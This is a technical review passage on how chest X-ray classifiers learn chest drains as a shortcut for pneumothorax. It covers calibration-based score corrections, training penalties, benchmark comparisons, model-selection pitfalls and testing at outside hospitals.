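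The problem could be worse for other devices. Pacemaker wires run into the heart, so even a perfect outline of an enlarged heart contains them. Fluid spread throughout the lungs has no small area to outline, and central lines and breathing tubes may cross any box drawn around it. In such cases a developer would have to combine location labels with a method that targets the device. A developer who has outlines of the device could also leave its pixels out of the loss, though the device would remain in the network's input as context.

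Another limit is that networks outline small pneumothoraces poorly. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, the best network after full training had a Dice score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.308 for small pneumothoraces without a chest tube and 0.248 for those with one. A network that misses most of a small pneumothorax does little to protect untreated patients, who most need that protection.

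Segmentation networks can also learn shortcuts. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, found that measurement marks left on images by clinicians affected where networks drew their outlines. The combination of centre-cropped training images and the zeros that networks add around an image's border also affected the outlines. Those zeros can reveal a pixel's position, so a network may learn to predict the target in the middle. A network trained mostly on pneumothoraces at the top of the lung could similarly learn to favour that area and miss air at the base of the chest in a patient lying flat.

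## Correcting scores separately for images with and without drains

Training with outlines requires building a new network. In September 2026, Kina and Petersen proposed a less demanding correction that adjusts a trained network's scores without changing the network, using one rule for images with a drain and another for images without. They also proposed a training penalty with the same aim. Both methods treat the shortcut as a problem of calibration, which is how well scores match the actual frequency of disease.

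### Why standard training favours drains

A model has calibrated scores if, for example, 60% of the images that score 0.6 show pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen argue that standard training calibrates scores separately for images with a drain and images without one.

Suppose 75% of the training images with a drain show pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. Two patients have lungs that look equally ambiguous, but only one has a drain. A network that can detect the drain minimizes its loss by giving that patient a score of 0.75 and the other 0.25. Both scores are correct for the training data. But in a new population where half the patients had pneumothorax and drains were unrelated to it, both patients should score 0.5, so the network's score would be too high for the patient with the drain and too low for the other.

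The theory behind this comes from fairness research. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a score with a nearly minimal loss must be nearly calibrated within each group, even if training never used the group labels. The average calibration error is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss, measured relative to the lowest loss possible for a score that uses both the image and the group. They also proved that when prevalence differs between groups, a score with a nearly minimal loss generally gives different average scores to patients with the same disease status, so standard training tends to violate equalized odds.

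Kina and Petersen write that the resulting classifier is "necessarily" miscalibrated for a population without the link. That claim is too strong for real networks because the guarantee is loose. An excess loss of only 0.01 still allows an average calibration error above 0.2. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) developed a related correction in *Beyond Invariance* and added a separate calibration step because neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

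Calibration within each stratum also doesn't mean that a model can find the disease. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt point out that a score equal to each group's average outcome is perfectly calibrated. In the invented training set, a network that detects only drains gives a score of 0.79 to images with drains and 0.06 to images without them, and these scores equal the disease rates in the two strata.

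### Moving both strata to a common prevalence

The correction after training has two parts. The developer fits a calibration curve for each stratum on images with disease and drain labels, then converts the calibrated scores to what they would be if both strata had the same prevalence. For a calibrated score p, a stratum prevalence π and a common prevalence c, the conversion is

new odds = p/(1 − p) × [c/(1 − c)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)],

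and the new score is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds. With prevalences of 75% and 25% and a common prevalence of 50%, two images change places:

| | Score | Odds | Stratum odds | New odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with drain | 0.60 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Image without drain | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The image with a drain scored higher before correction, but 0.60 is low for a stratum in which 75% of images show pneumothorax, so its lungs must look healthier than usual for that stratum. The image without a drain scored well above its stratum's 25% average, so its lungs look more suspicious.

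On the log-odds scale, the conversion subtracts 1.1 from the score of every image with a drain and adds 1.1 to the score of every image without one. For the invented set, the two shifts differ by log 57, or about 4.0, which is the drain bonus that standard training favours there. Changing the common prevalence shifts all scores by the same amount, so it affects the decision threshold but not the AUROC.

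The adjusted scores are no longer correct probabilities for the original patients. If 75% of a hospital's patients with drains have a pneumothorax, the image that now scores 0.33 still has a 60% chance of showing one.

The method also needs misaligned images. If every image with a drain shows pneumothorax, the stratum odds are infinite and the formula fails. If only a few images are misaligned, the shift is imprecise. If the developer of the invented set used a quarter of it for calibration, the difference of 4.0 between the shifts would have a 95% interval of about ±0.9.

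### Matching average scores during training

The training penalty compares average scores between strata within each disease class. A simple version adds this to the disease loss:

λ × [(m₁₁ − m₁₀)² + (m₀₁ − m₀₀)²].

Here m₁₁ and m₁₀ are the average scores of pneumothorax images with and without a drain, and m₀₁ and m₀₀ are the same averages for disease-free images. If the four averages are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.18λ.

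This method resembles the distance penalties of Makar and colleagues, but it acts on the final score instead of the features and matches only averages. It can also be used to train a new head on a frozen encoder, and the model doesn't need a drain label in use.

A drain can still affect individual scores when the averages match. If all disease-free images without drains score 0.3, while half of those with drains score 0 and half score 0.6, the averages match but the images scoring 0.6 will still cause false alarms. The averages are also noisy when a training batch contains only one or two images from a rare group.

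At least one released model, MedCLIP, has the gap that the penalty targets. When Pedersen and colleagues attached classifiers to its image encoder, average confidence in the last blocks was 0.35 to 0.41 for NIH images with pneumothorax and below 0.25 for disease-free images. Disease-free images with a drain had higher confidence than those without one.

### The benchmark

Kina and Petersen tested both methods on confounded training sets from CheXpert and SIIM-ACR, with the link between drains and pneumothorax set at 75%. They trained a whole DenseNet on each dataset. On CheXpert, they also trained heads on two frozen encoders, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, which were pretrained on large collections of medical images. They tested on the small balanced sets described earlier, with 25 images per disease-device group, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

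The competing methods were an adversarial method, a distance penalty applied within disease classes, Just Train Twice, and deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer on balanced images. The distance penalty had two variants, and the table shows the one used with all three encoders. Each cell gives aligned AUROC, then misaligned AUROC.

| Encoder and data | Training | Original scores | Adjusted scores |
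|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | Standard | 0.995, 0.226 | about 0.73, 0.73 |
| | Last layer refitted | 0.806, 0.452 | 0.720, 0.590 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | Standard | 0.991, 0.496 | 0.893, 0.731 |
| | Penalty | 0.873, 0.613 | 0.861, 0.630 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | Standard | 0.893, 0.568 | 0.757, 0.874 |
| | Penalty | 0.681, 0.857 | 0.577, 0.912 |
| | Last layer refitted | 0.731, 0.630 | 0.767, 0.610 |
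| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | Standard | 0.898, 0.642 | 0.730, 0.893 |
| | Penalty | 0.773, 0.890 | 0.683, 0.943 |
| | Last layer refitted | 0.747, 0.689 | 0.758, 0.686 |

Adjusting the scores of a standard network raised misaligned AUROC in all four settings. On SIIM-ACR, the adjustment worked better than the penalty on both measures. On the frozen encoders, the adjustment and the penalty alone gave similar results.

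Kina and Petersen conclude that both methods clearly outperform all the competing ones, but the test is too small to distinguish a misaligned AUROC of 0.73 from the 0.68 that one competing method reached on CheXpert.

The comparison also omits some strong alternatives. Kina and Petersen did not run group DRO, and they did not report results for a network trained on group-balanced images, although balancing did well in several of the studies described earlier. They did refit the last layer on balanced images, but the misaligned AUROC of the refitted DenseNet had a standard deviation of 0.12 over the ten runs, which suggests that the refitting set was too small or that the method was unstable for some other reason.

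In Kina and Petersen's comparison on SIIM-ACR, the adjusted standard network did better than the location-label method of Saab and colleagues. But the network's misaligned AUROC of 0.73 is below the 0.82 that Saab and colleagues themselves measured with outlines. The two studies divided the images differently, and only Kina and Petersen fixed the strength of the link in training, so these figures don't show which method is better.

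### A removed offset

Removing a drain bonus can raise misaligned AUROC without improving pneumothorax detection, as it did in the toy model. The same normal distributions can be used to test whether this explains the whole gain on CheXpert. If the DenseNet's scores were perfectly calibrated to prevalences of 75% and 25%, the misaligned AUROC of 0.226 determines how much disease evidence came from the lungs. With that amount, aligned AUROC should be 0.99, and removing the difference in prevalence should bring both AUROCs to 0.77. The measured values were 0.995 and about 0.73.

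This agreement supports Kina and Petersen's account of the shortcut. It also means removing the drain bonus is enough to explain the whole rise from 0.226 to 0.73.

Such an adjustment keeps the order of images within each stratum, except that flat stretches in a calibration curve can create ties. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) describes this kind of correction as merging two ranked lists, changing only how they interleave.

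The merging alone can have a large effect. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* adjusted one racial group's scores in a model that predicts reoffending, while keeping the ordering within each group the same. The two AUROCs between groups, which correspond to aligned and misaligned AUROC, were 0.60 and 0.81 before the adjustment and both about 0.72 after it. Overall AUROC fell slightly, from 0.743 to 0.730.

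Kina and Petersen's results table gives aligned AUROC, misaligned AUROC and their harmonic mean, but not within-stratum AUROC. This omission matters little for the adjustment, which should hardly change within-stratum AUROC. It matters more for the penalty, which changes the network itself and could make it better or worse at finding pneumothorax.

The adjustment is therefore useful mainly when patients with and without drains share a worklist. For software that reads only images without drains, a suitable threshold would lead to the same decisions as the adjustment.

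### Signs of overcorrection

After the adjustment, misaligned AUROC exceeded aligned AUROC with both frozen encoders, which may indicate overcorrection. In the toy model fitted to the adjusted MedSigLIP results, a drain lowers the score by about 0.3.

Chance could explain this reversal. With 25 images per group, the difference between 0.874 and 0.757 is about 1.4 times its standard error. The difference for MedImageInsight is 1.9 times its standard error, but it comes from the same test images. If the misaligned images happened to be easy, both encoders would appear overcorrected.

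The reversal could also occur without overcorrection if many of the treated lungs had re-expanded, leaving less to detect in the pneumothorax images with drains.

The cause may be technical, however. If standard training had calibrated the original MedSigLIP scores to 75% and 25%, a misaligned AUROC of 0.57 would go with an aligned AUROC of about 0.98, but the measured aligned AUROC was 0.89. The classifier therefore seems to have used the drain less than the theory predicts. A good calibration curve for each stratum would correct for this before the conversion. If the curves fit poorly, the conversion subtracts more for the drain than the classifier had added.

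The overcorrection described earlier, when the penalty and the adjustment were combined on MedSigLIP, is clearer because the two AUROCs differ by 3.6 standard errors. The penalty had already reversed their order, and the adjustment widened the gap. A developer should therefore use only one of the two methods, or check whether any drain bonus remains after the first before applying the second.

### Does the encoder keep its disease features?

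Kina and Petersen interpret the gain on CheXpert as a sign that the shortcut damages the classification head but not the encoder's representation of the image. If so, developers could repair existing networks with little effort instead of retraining them.

The adjusted AUROC of 0.73 shows that the DenseNet's final score still contained useful evidence of disease from the lungs. The adjustment uses only that score and the drain label. If the DenseNet had learned only to detect the drain, all images in a stratum would have the same score, and the adjusted AUROC would be 0.5. The encoder must therefore have contained evidence from the lungs too.

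The refitting results on photographs, described earlier, support the same conclusion, as do those in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which introduced deep feature reweighting.

Confounded training may still have damaged the DenseNet's encoder, even though the information survived. A DenseNet trained on data without the link might have reached a higher AUROC, but the benchmark doesn't include one. The frozen encoders, which Kina and Petersen's confounded training set had not altered, did better after the adjustment, with a harmonic mean of about 0.81 for MedSigLIP against 0.73 for the DenseNet. This could be because confounded training harmed the DenseNet's encoder, or just because the frozen encoders had learned from more images.

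The refitted DenseNet result also fits this interpretation poorly. If the problem were only in the head, fitting a new one to balanced images should fix it, but misaligned AUROC reached only 0.452. This is weak evidence against the encoder, because results varied widely between runs and refitting on too few images would fail even with good features.

Sun and colleagues are more pessimistic, warning that a model which overfits to a shortcut may not learn robust features, which makes it hard to correct afterwards even with calibration. Each view may hold at a different strength of confounding. At 75%, a quarter of the training images are misaligned, so training strongly favours learning features of the lungs. In the invented set, only 9% are misaligned.

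Training the same network at several strengths of confounding would help settle this. If within-stratum AUROC stayed the same as the confounding grew stronger, Kina and Petersen's interpretation would hold. If it fell, adjusting the scores after training could not make up for what the network had failed to learn.

### When the drain label is missing or wrong

The adjustment requires a label showing whether each new patient has a drain. Staff could enter the label by hand, or a drain detector could supply it, but a wrong label shifts the score in the wrong direction. In the worked example, the score for an image without a drain should rise from 0.40 to 0.67, but it falls to 0.18 if the detector wrongly finds a drain. If the detector misses a drain, a treated patient's score rises from 0.60 to 0.82 instead of falling to 0.33.

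Falsely labeling a drain is more dangerous than missing one because it can hide an untreated pneumothorax. Zhao and colleagues' detector missed no drains in its test on pneumothorax images, but its accuracy was 97.1%, so all of its errors were false drain labels on patients with an undrained pneumothorax, who are the most important to find. A low detection threshold makes sense for finding rare training images, but it would be a poor choice for correcting scores.

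Using the probability of a drain instead of a yes-or-no label can reduce these errors. Sun and colleagues train a network to predict disease and group jointly. For drains, the network would give each image four probabilities, one for each combination of disease and drain status. The developer would divide each probability by that combination's share of the training data, rescale the four results to add up to 1, and add the two in which disease is present.

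Suppose the network's estimated probability that an image shows a drain is 90%, and its estimated probability of pneumothorax is 60% if there is a drain and 40% if there isn't. With the same prevalences as before and equal numbers of images with and without drains, the corrected score is 0.37, slightly above the 0.33 it would be if the drain were certain. The method needs drain labels only for training.

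The correction can also be part of the training loss. In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add a constant to the network's output during training that reflects how common each combination of label and shortcut is. In the worked example, the constant would be +1.1 on the log-odds scale for images with a drain and −1.1 for those without. Because the constant already accounts for the difference in prevalence, learning to raise scores for images with drains no longer lowers the loss. The developer leaves the constant out after training, so new images don't need drain labels.

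Liu, Zhang and colleagues proved that, when each image's group is known with certainty, the optimal solution for this loss maximises accuracy averaged across the groups. They estimated the groups with a second network deliberately biased towards the shortcut. On coloured digits, when only 0.5% of the training images departed from the usual pairing of colour and digit, accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method.

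Sun and colleagues tested a similar loss with known groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.4%, about the same as for group DRO (88.0%) and subsampling (88.9%). On CelebA it was 84.7%, somewhat lower than for group DRO (87.4%) and subsampling (87.1%). Neither study tested drains. Kina and Petersen's training sets would be good for comparing this loss with adjustment after training, because both methods are meant to shift scores in the same way, but only the loss can change what the encoder learns.

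### Using the local prevalence

Adjusting scores for images with and without drains to the same disease prevalence removes the drain as evidence. Sun and colleagues instead want to use such evidence correctly at each hospital. They use the same formula but adjust scores to the hospital's own mix of groups, defined by disease and device.

They estimate this mix from unlabelled images. Starting with the training proportions, they compute each new image's probability of belonging to each group, average these probabilities over all the images to get new proportions, and repeat until the proportions stop changing. In *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose another way to adjust predictions to such shifts without labels from the new site.

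Sun and colleagues tested their method on CheXpert images, with pleural effusion as the disease and patient sex as the shortcut. They trained on data in which the two were strongly linked and tested on 21 populations, ranging from a complete link in one direction to a complete link in the other. The AUROC of standard training fell steadily as the populations moved away from the training data. Methods that ignored sex had about the same AUROC everywhere. The adapted model did about as well as those methods where sex and effusion were unrelated, and better where the two were linked.

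For drains, this approach would suit a hospital that wants the most accurate probability for every patient, but not one that wants to find untreated pneumothoraces in a shared worklist. The drain would again raise the scores of treated patients wherever drains and pneumothorax occur together.

It also assumes that images within each disease-device group look the same at every hospital, and that only the group sizes differ. Local treatment practice can easily break this assumption. If one hospital drains only large pneumothoraces and another also drains small ones, both the drained and undrained cases will look different between the two hospitals, and adjusting the group proportions cannot correct for that.

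## Tuning the method and confirming the gain at another hospital

Every correction described so far has at least one setting the developer must choose, such as the strength of a penalty, the weight on rare groups or the length of training. A poor choice can leave the shortcut in place or reverse it. Developers usually make this choice with images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, so they also need to check that the gain holds at other hospitals.

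### Choosing the settings

Developers typically train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on validation images held out of training. If they draw these images at random from the training collection, drains and pneumothorax occur together as often as in training, so using the shortcut lowers the average validation loss. In the toy model, removing the drain bonus lowered the ordinary AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76, so a developer who compared penalty strengths by this measure would choose the weakest penalty.

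The same problem affects when to stop training. Izmailov and colleagues found that the worst-group accuracy of reweighted networks fell late in training on several datasets, possibly because the last layer came to rely more on the shortcut. They therefore also reported the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. Choosing by average validation loss could have led to a later version.

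Worst-group accuracy and the harmonic mean of aligned and misaligned AUROC both score misaligned images separately, so they work even when the validation set is confounded, but they require drain labels. Because the harmonic mean can hide overcorrection, a developer who tunes on it should also check that the two AUROCs are similar. For software that will only read images without drains, the within-stratum AUROC for those images is enough.

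A better selection rule helps little if every candidate relies on the drain. Kina and Petersen selected standard classifiers on frozen encoders by either average loss or the harmonic mean. On test images, the two rules gave harmonic means of 0.694 and 0.696 for MedSigLIP, and 0.749 and 0.747 for MedImageInsight. After they adjusted the scores for drains, the MedSigLIP classifier chosen by average loss did better (0.811 against 0.762), while the two MedImageInsight classifiers remained about equal. Average loss may therefore be good enough for choosing a model whose scores the developer will adjust later.

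### Selecting without drain labels

Some methods need no device labels for training, but developers usually need them to select the final model. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of shortcut learning, lists this as an obstacle to using such methods in medicine. Published comparisons can hide the problem. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selected the version of each method with the best worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to compute, even for methods that ignore those labels during training.

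*Change is Hard* (2023) tested worst-class accuracy as a substitute that needs only disease labels. For pneumothorax, this is the lower of sensitivity and specificity. Selecting models by this measure reduced worst-group accuracy by only 2.4% on average, compared with using group labels. It was the best substitute on 10 of 12 datasets.

This substitute could fail badly for drains. In the toy model with the invented mix, the best worst-class accuracy is about 85% with a drain bonus of 4, compared with 69% with no bonus. The shortcut raises both sensitivity and specificity because most images in each class are aligned.

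*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) instead splits the validation images of each class into two parts that are meant to contain different shares of the rare group. The developer then selects the model with the highest accuracy on whichever part it handles worst. With one splitting algorithm, the rare group's share differed between the two parts by 28.7 percentage points on average. But the split needs to separate images by drain, and a developer without drain labels cannot check whether it does.

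### When small groups select noise

Drain labels do not help much if the validation set has too few misaligned images. In the PadChest data of Pedersen and colleagues, the group with drains had only four cases of pneumothorax, so one image would change the sensitivity measured in that group by 25 percentage points.

Suppose the developer of the invented set holds out a quarter of it for validation, including 10 disease-free images with drains, and compares 50 settings, the number Kina and Petersen tried for each correction method. If every setting is truly 60% accurate on such images and the errors are independent, the best of the 50 will appear about 92% accurate. With 200 such images, it would appear about 68% accurate. Real models tend to make errors on the same images, which makes the exaggeration smaller.

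The developer may also pick the wrong model. If one model is 60% accurate in this group and another is 70% accurate, the worse one will score higher on 10 images about 24% of the time and tie another 17% of the time. With 200 images, it will score higher only about 2% of the time.

Trying fewer settings reduces this risk. Cross-validation, in which the developer repeats training with a different quarter of the data held out each time, also helps because all 40 disease-free images with drains contribute to the choice. Even with both steps, the chosen setting's validation result is not a fair estimate of its performance, because the developer chose that setting for its high result.

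That estimate has to come from a test set that was not used for training or selection. The test set should include all four disease-device groups and share no patients with the other data. Zhao and colleagues gave their coding agent no access to the test images until its search was over, and forbade further tuning if the test results were poor. The agent accepted even tiny validation gains, so it may have kept some useless changes, but those changes could not inflate the test results.

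### What the correction costs

How much a correction lowers AUROC depends on the mix of patients. We can see this by comparing two models on the invented mix and on an emergency department where drains are rare. Suppose that of 1,000 emergency patients, 45 have only a pneumothorax, 10 have only a drain, 5 have both and 940 have neither.

The uncorrected model is the toy model with a drain bonus of 4. The corrected model has no bonus but has learned slightly more about the lungs, so its average score differs by 1.2 between diseased and disease-free patients instead of 1. AUROC is then:

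| Patients | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Without drains | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Invented mix | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Emergency department | 0.78 | 0.80 |

On the invented mix, the correction seems to lower AUROC by 0.12, because 71% of the pairs are aligned and can be ranked correctly from the drain alone. In the emergency department, only 10% of pairs are aligned, and the corrected model has the higher AUROC. If the correction had removed the bonus without improving detection, AUROC there would have fallen only from 0.78 to 0.76.

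If each model's threshold is set to give a false alarm for 10% of the disease-free emergency patients, the uncorrected model detects all 5 treated pneumothoraces and about 17 of the 45 untreated ones. The corrected model detects about 2 of the treated and about 21 of the untreated.

Training with outlines raised both the ordinary and the misaligned AUROC on SIIM-ACR, so *The Clever Hans Mirage* goes too far in calling the trade-off between worst-group and average performance "irreconcilable". Any loss in average performance depends on how much evidence the shortcut provides and on whether the correction also improves disease detection.

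*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied corrections for shortcuts based on age, race and sex, not devices. Several methods, including group DRO and adversarial removal, reduced differences in missed diagnoses between groups with little loss of AUROC at the original hospital. A patient's sex or race is usually much less predictive of disease than a chest drain, so ignoring sex or race should reduce performance less. But the fairer models still did worse on other measures, such as average precision for some findings.

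### Matching patients by their medical history

An ordinary test compares diseased patients with disease-free patients who may have very different medical histories. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) tested what happens when the histories are similar, using MIMIC-CXR radiographs of patients with at least one earlier hospital admission.

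The team first trained a classifier to predict pneumothorax from the discharge summaries of those earlier admissions, without the radiograph. Its AUROC was 0.712. In a simpler classifier based on word counts, "tube" and "pigtail" were among the ten most informative words.

The team then paired each pneumothorax image with a disease-free image from a patient with nearly the same predicted risk. An algorithm chose the pairs that minimized the total difference in risk. Matching kept nearly all the pneumothorax images in the test but removed most of the disease-free ones. In the matched set, a model could no longer do well just by inferring the patient's earlier history.

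A standard image network's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.879 on the full test set to 0.722 on the matched patients. Because the diseased images hardly changed, the drop must come from the choice of disease-free images. The network may have relied on signs of the patient's history, including devices. But Wang and colleagues point out that disease-free patients with a high predicted risk may simply be harder to classify. For instance, scarring or earlier lung surgery could make their radiographs resemble those of patients with pneumothorax.

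The matching also does not balance current drains, because the summaries were written before the current admission and leave out any drain inserted during it. The fall of 0.157 is therefore a reason to be cautious about ordinary test results, but it does not measure the drain shortcut.

Matching would be more informative if it were used to compare a model before and after correction. If the corrected model lost less AUROC than the uncorrected one on the same matched patients, that would suggest it relied less on their history. Drain labels would still be needed to show that it relied less on drains in particular.

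### Why a correction may not transfer

Hospitals differ in how often they use drains, which drains they use, and how common pneumothorax is among their images. In the six collections that Yang and colleagues used, the share of images labelled as pneumothorax ranged from 0.3% in PadChest to 28.4% in SIIM-ACR. A threshold that works for one collection may therefore produce far too many or too few alarms in another.

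The correction can also be wrong for a new hospital. Suppose a network adds 4 to the log-odds score of images with the thick drains common at the first hospital, so the developer subtracts 4 whenever staff record a drain. If the second hospital uses thinner drains that the network often misses, the network will often add little or nothing. The correction will still subtract 4, so patients with drains will often score too low.

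A training penalty can also be too narrow. It may stop a network from responding to the drains in its training images but not to a different type of tube. If that tube is common among patients with pneumothorax, the developer has to correct for it too.

Yang and colleagues tested whether fairness corrections still work at a different hospital. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four findings, four demographic attributes and six training methods, and tested them on a combination of the other five collections. For most findings, they measured fairness as the difference between groups in the share of diseased patients that the model missed.

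Networks with a higher AUROC at the original hospital also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere. Fairness at the original hospital was a much less reliable predictor of fairness elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

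The team also compared eight ways of choosing a network using only data from the original hospital. They first excluded networks with a much lower AUROC than the best standard network. Among the rest, choosing the network whose features contained the least demographic information gave fairer results at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap. Adversarial removal was the best training method on average.

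These averages cover 42 combinations of test collection, finding and attribute. The published p-value for the comparison of selection rules, about 10⁻⁹⁴, is too small to have come from a rank test on 42 results. The team probably applied the test to bootstrap resamples, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

Before trying this selection rule on drains, a developer should measure each network's information about drains separately in patients with and without pneumothorax, as with the probes described earlier. Otherwise the rule could favour a network that detects pneumothorax poorly.

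### A drain correction tested at other hospitals

Zhao and colleagues did test a drain correction on outside data. They compared their corrected NIH model, which combined several changes, with one developed without the drain correction. AUROC among patients without drains rose in every collection they tested, including these three:

| Test images | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
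| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya (Japan) | 0.701 | 0.898 |

The SIIM-ACR result is the weakest evidence of transfer. Yang and colleagues list both SIIM-ACR and the NIH images as coming from Bethesda, Maryland, so this was not a test at a new hospital. Some patients may appear in both collections.

The gains in Vietnam and Japan are large. They are gains in within-stratum AUROC, which would not change if the model simply stopped adding a constant amount to the score of every image with a drain. The corrected model must therefore have become better at detecting pneumothorax in these patients. It may have learned more from the lungs because the drain was less useful, but mixup, label smoothing or more thorough tuning could also explain the improvement.

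Measured dependence on drains also fell at the outside hospitals. This result relies on the team's drain detector, but nobody checked its labels there, and drains may look different at those hospitals. In a few days, an expert could check the most important images, which are those of disease-free patients for whom the detector reported a drain.

All of these tests used images that hospitals had already collected. There are no published results from prospective tests of the drain corrections described earlier. In a prospective test, the model scores new patients as they arrive and researchers follow up the diagnoses. Three of the six clinicians who tried Zhao and colleagues' system said its models needed extensive external testing before clinical use.

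A prospective test could hide the scores from staff so that a poor correction would not affect care. With the emergency-department mix above, the test would need about 4,400 patients to collect 200 untreated pneumothoraces, and about 20,000 to collect 200 disease-free patients with drains. Adding patients from a ward where drains are common would supply the second group much faster.
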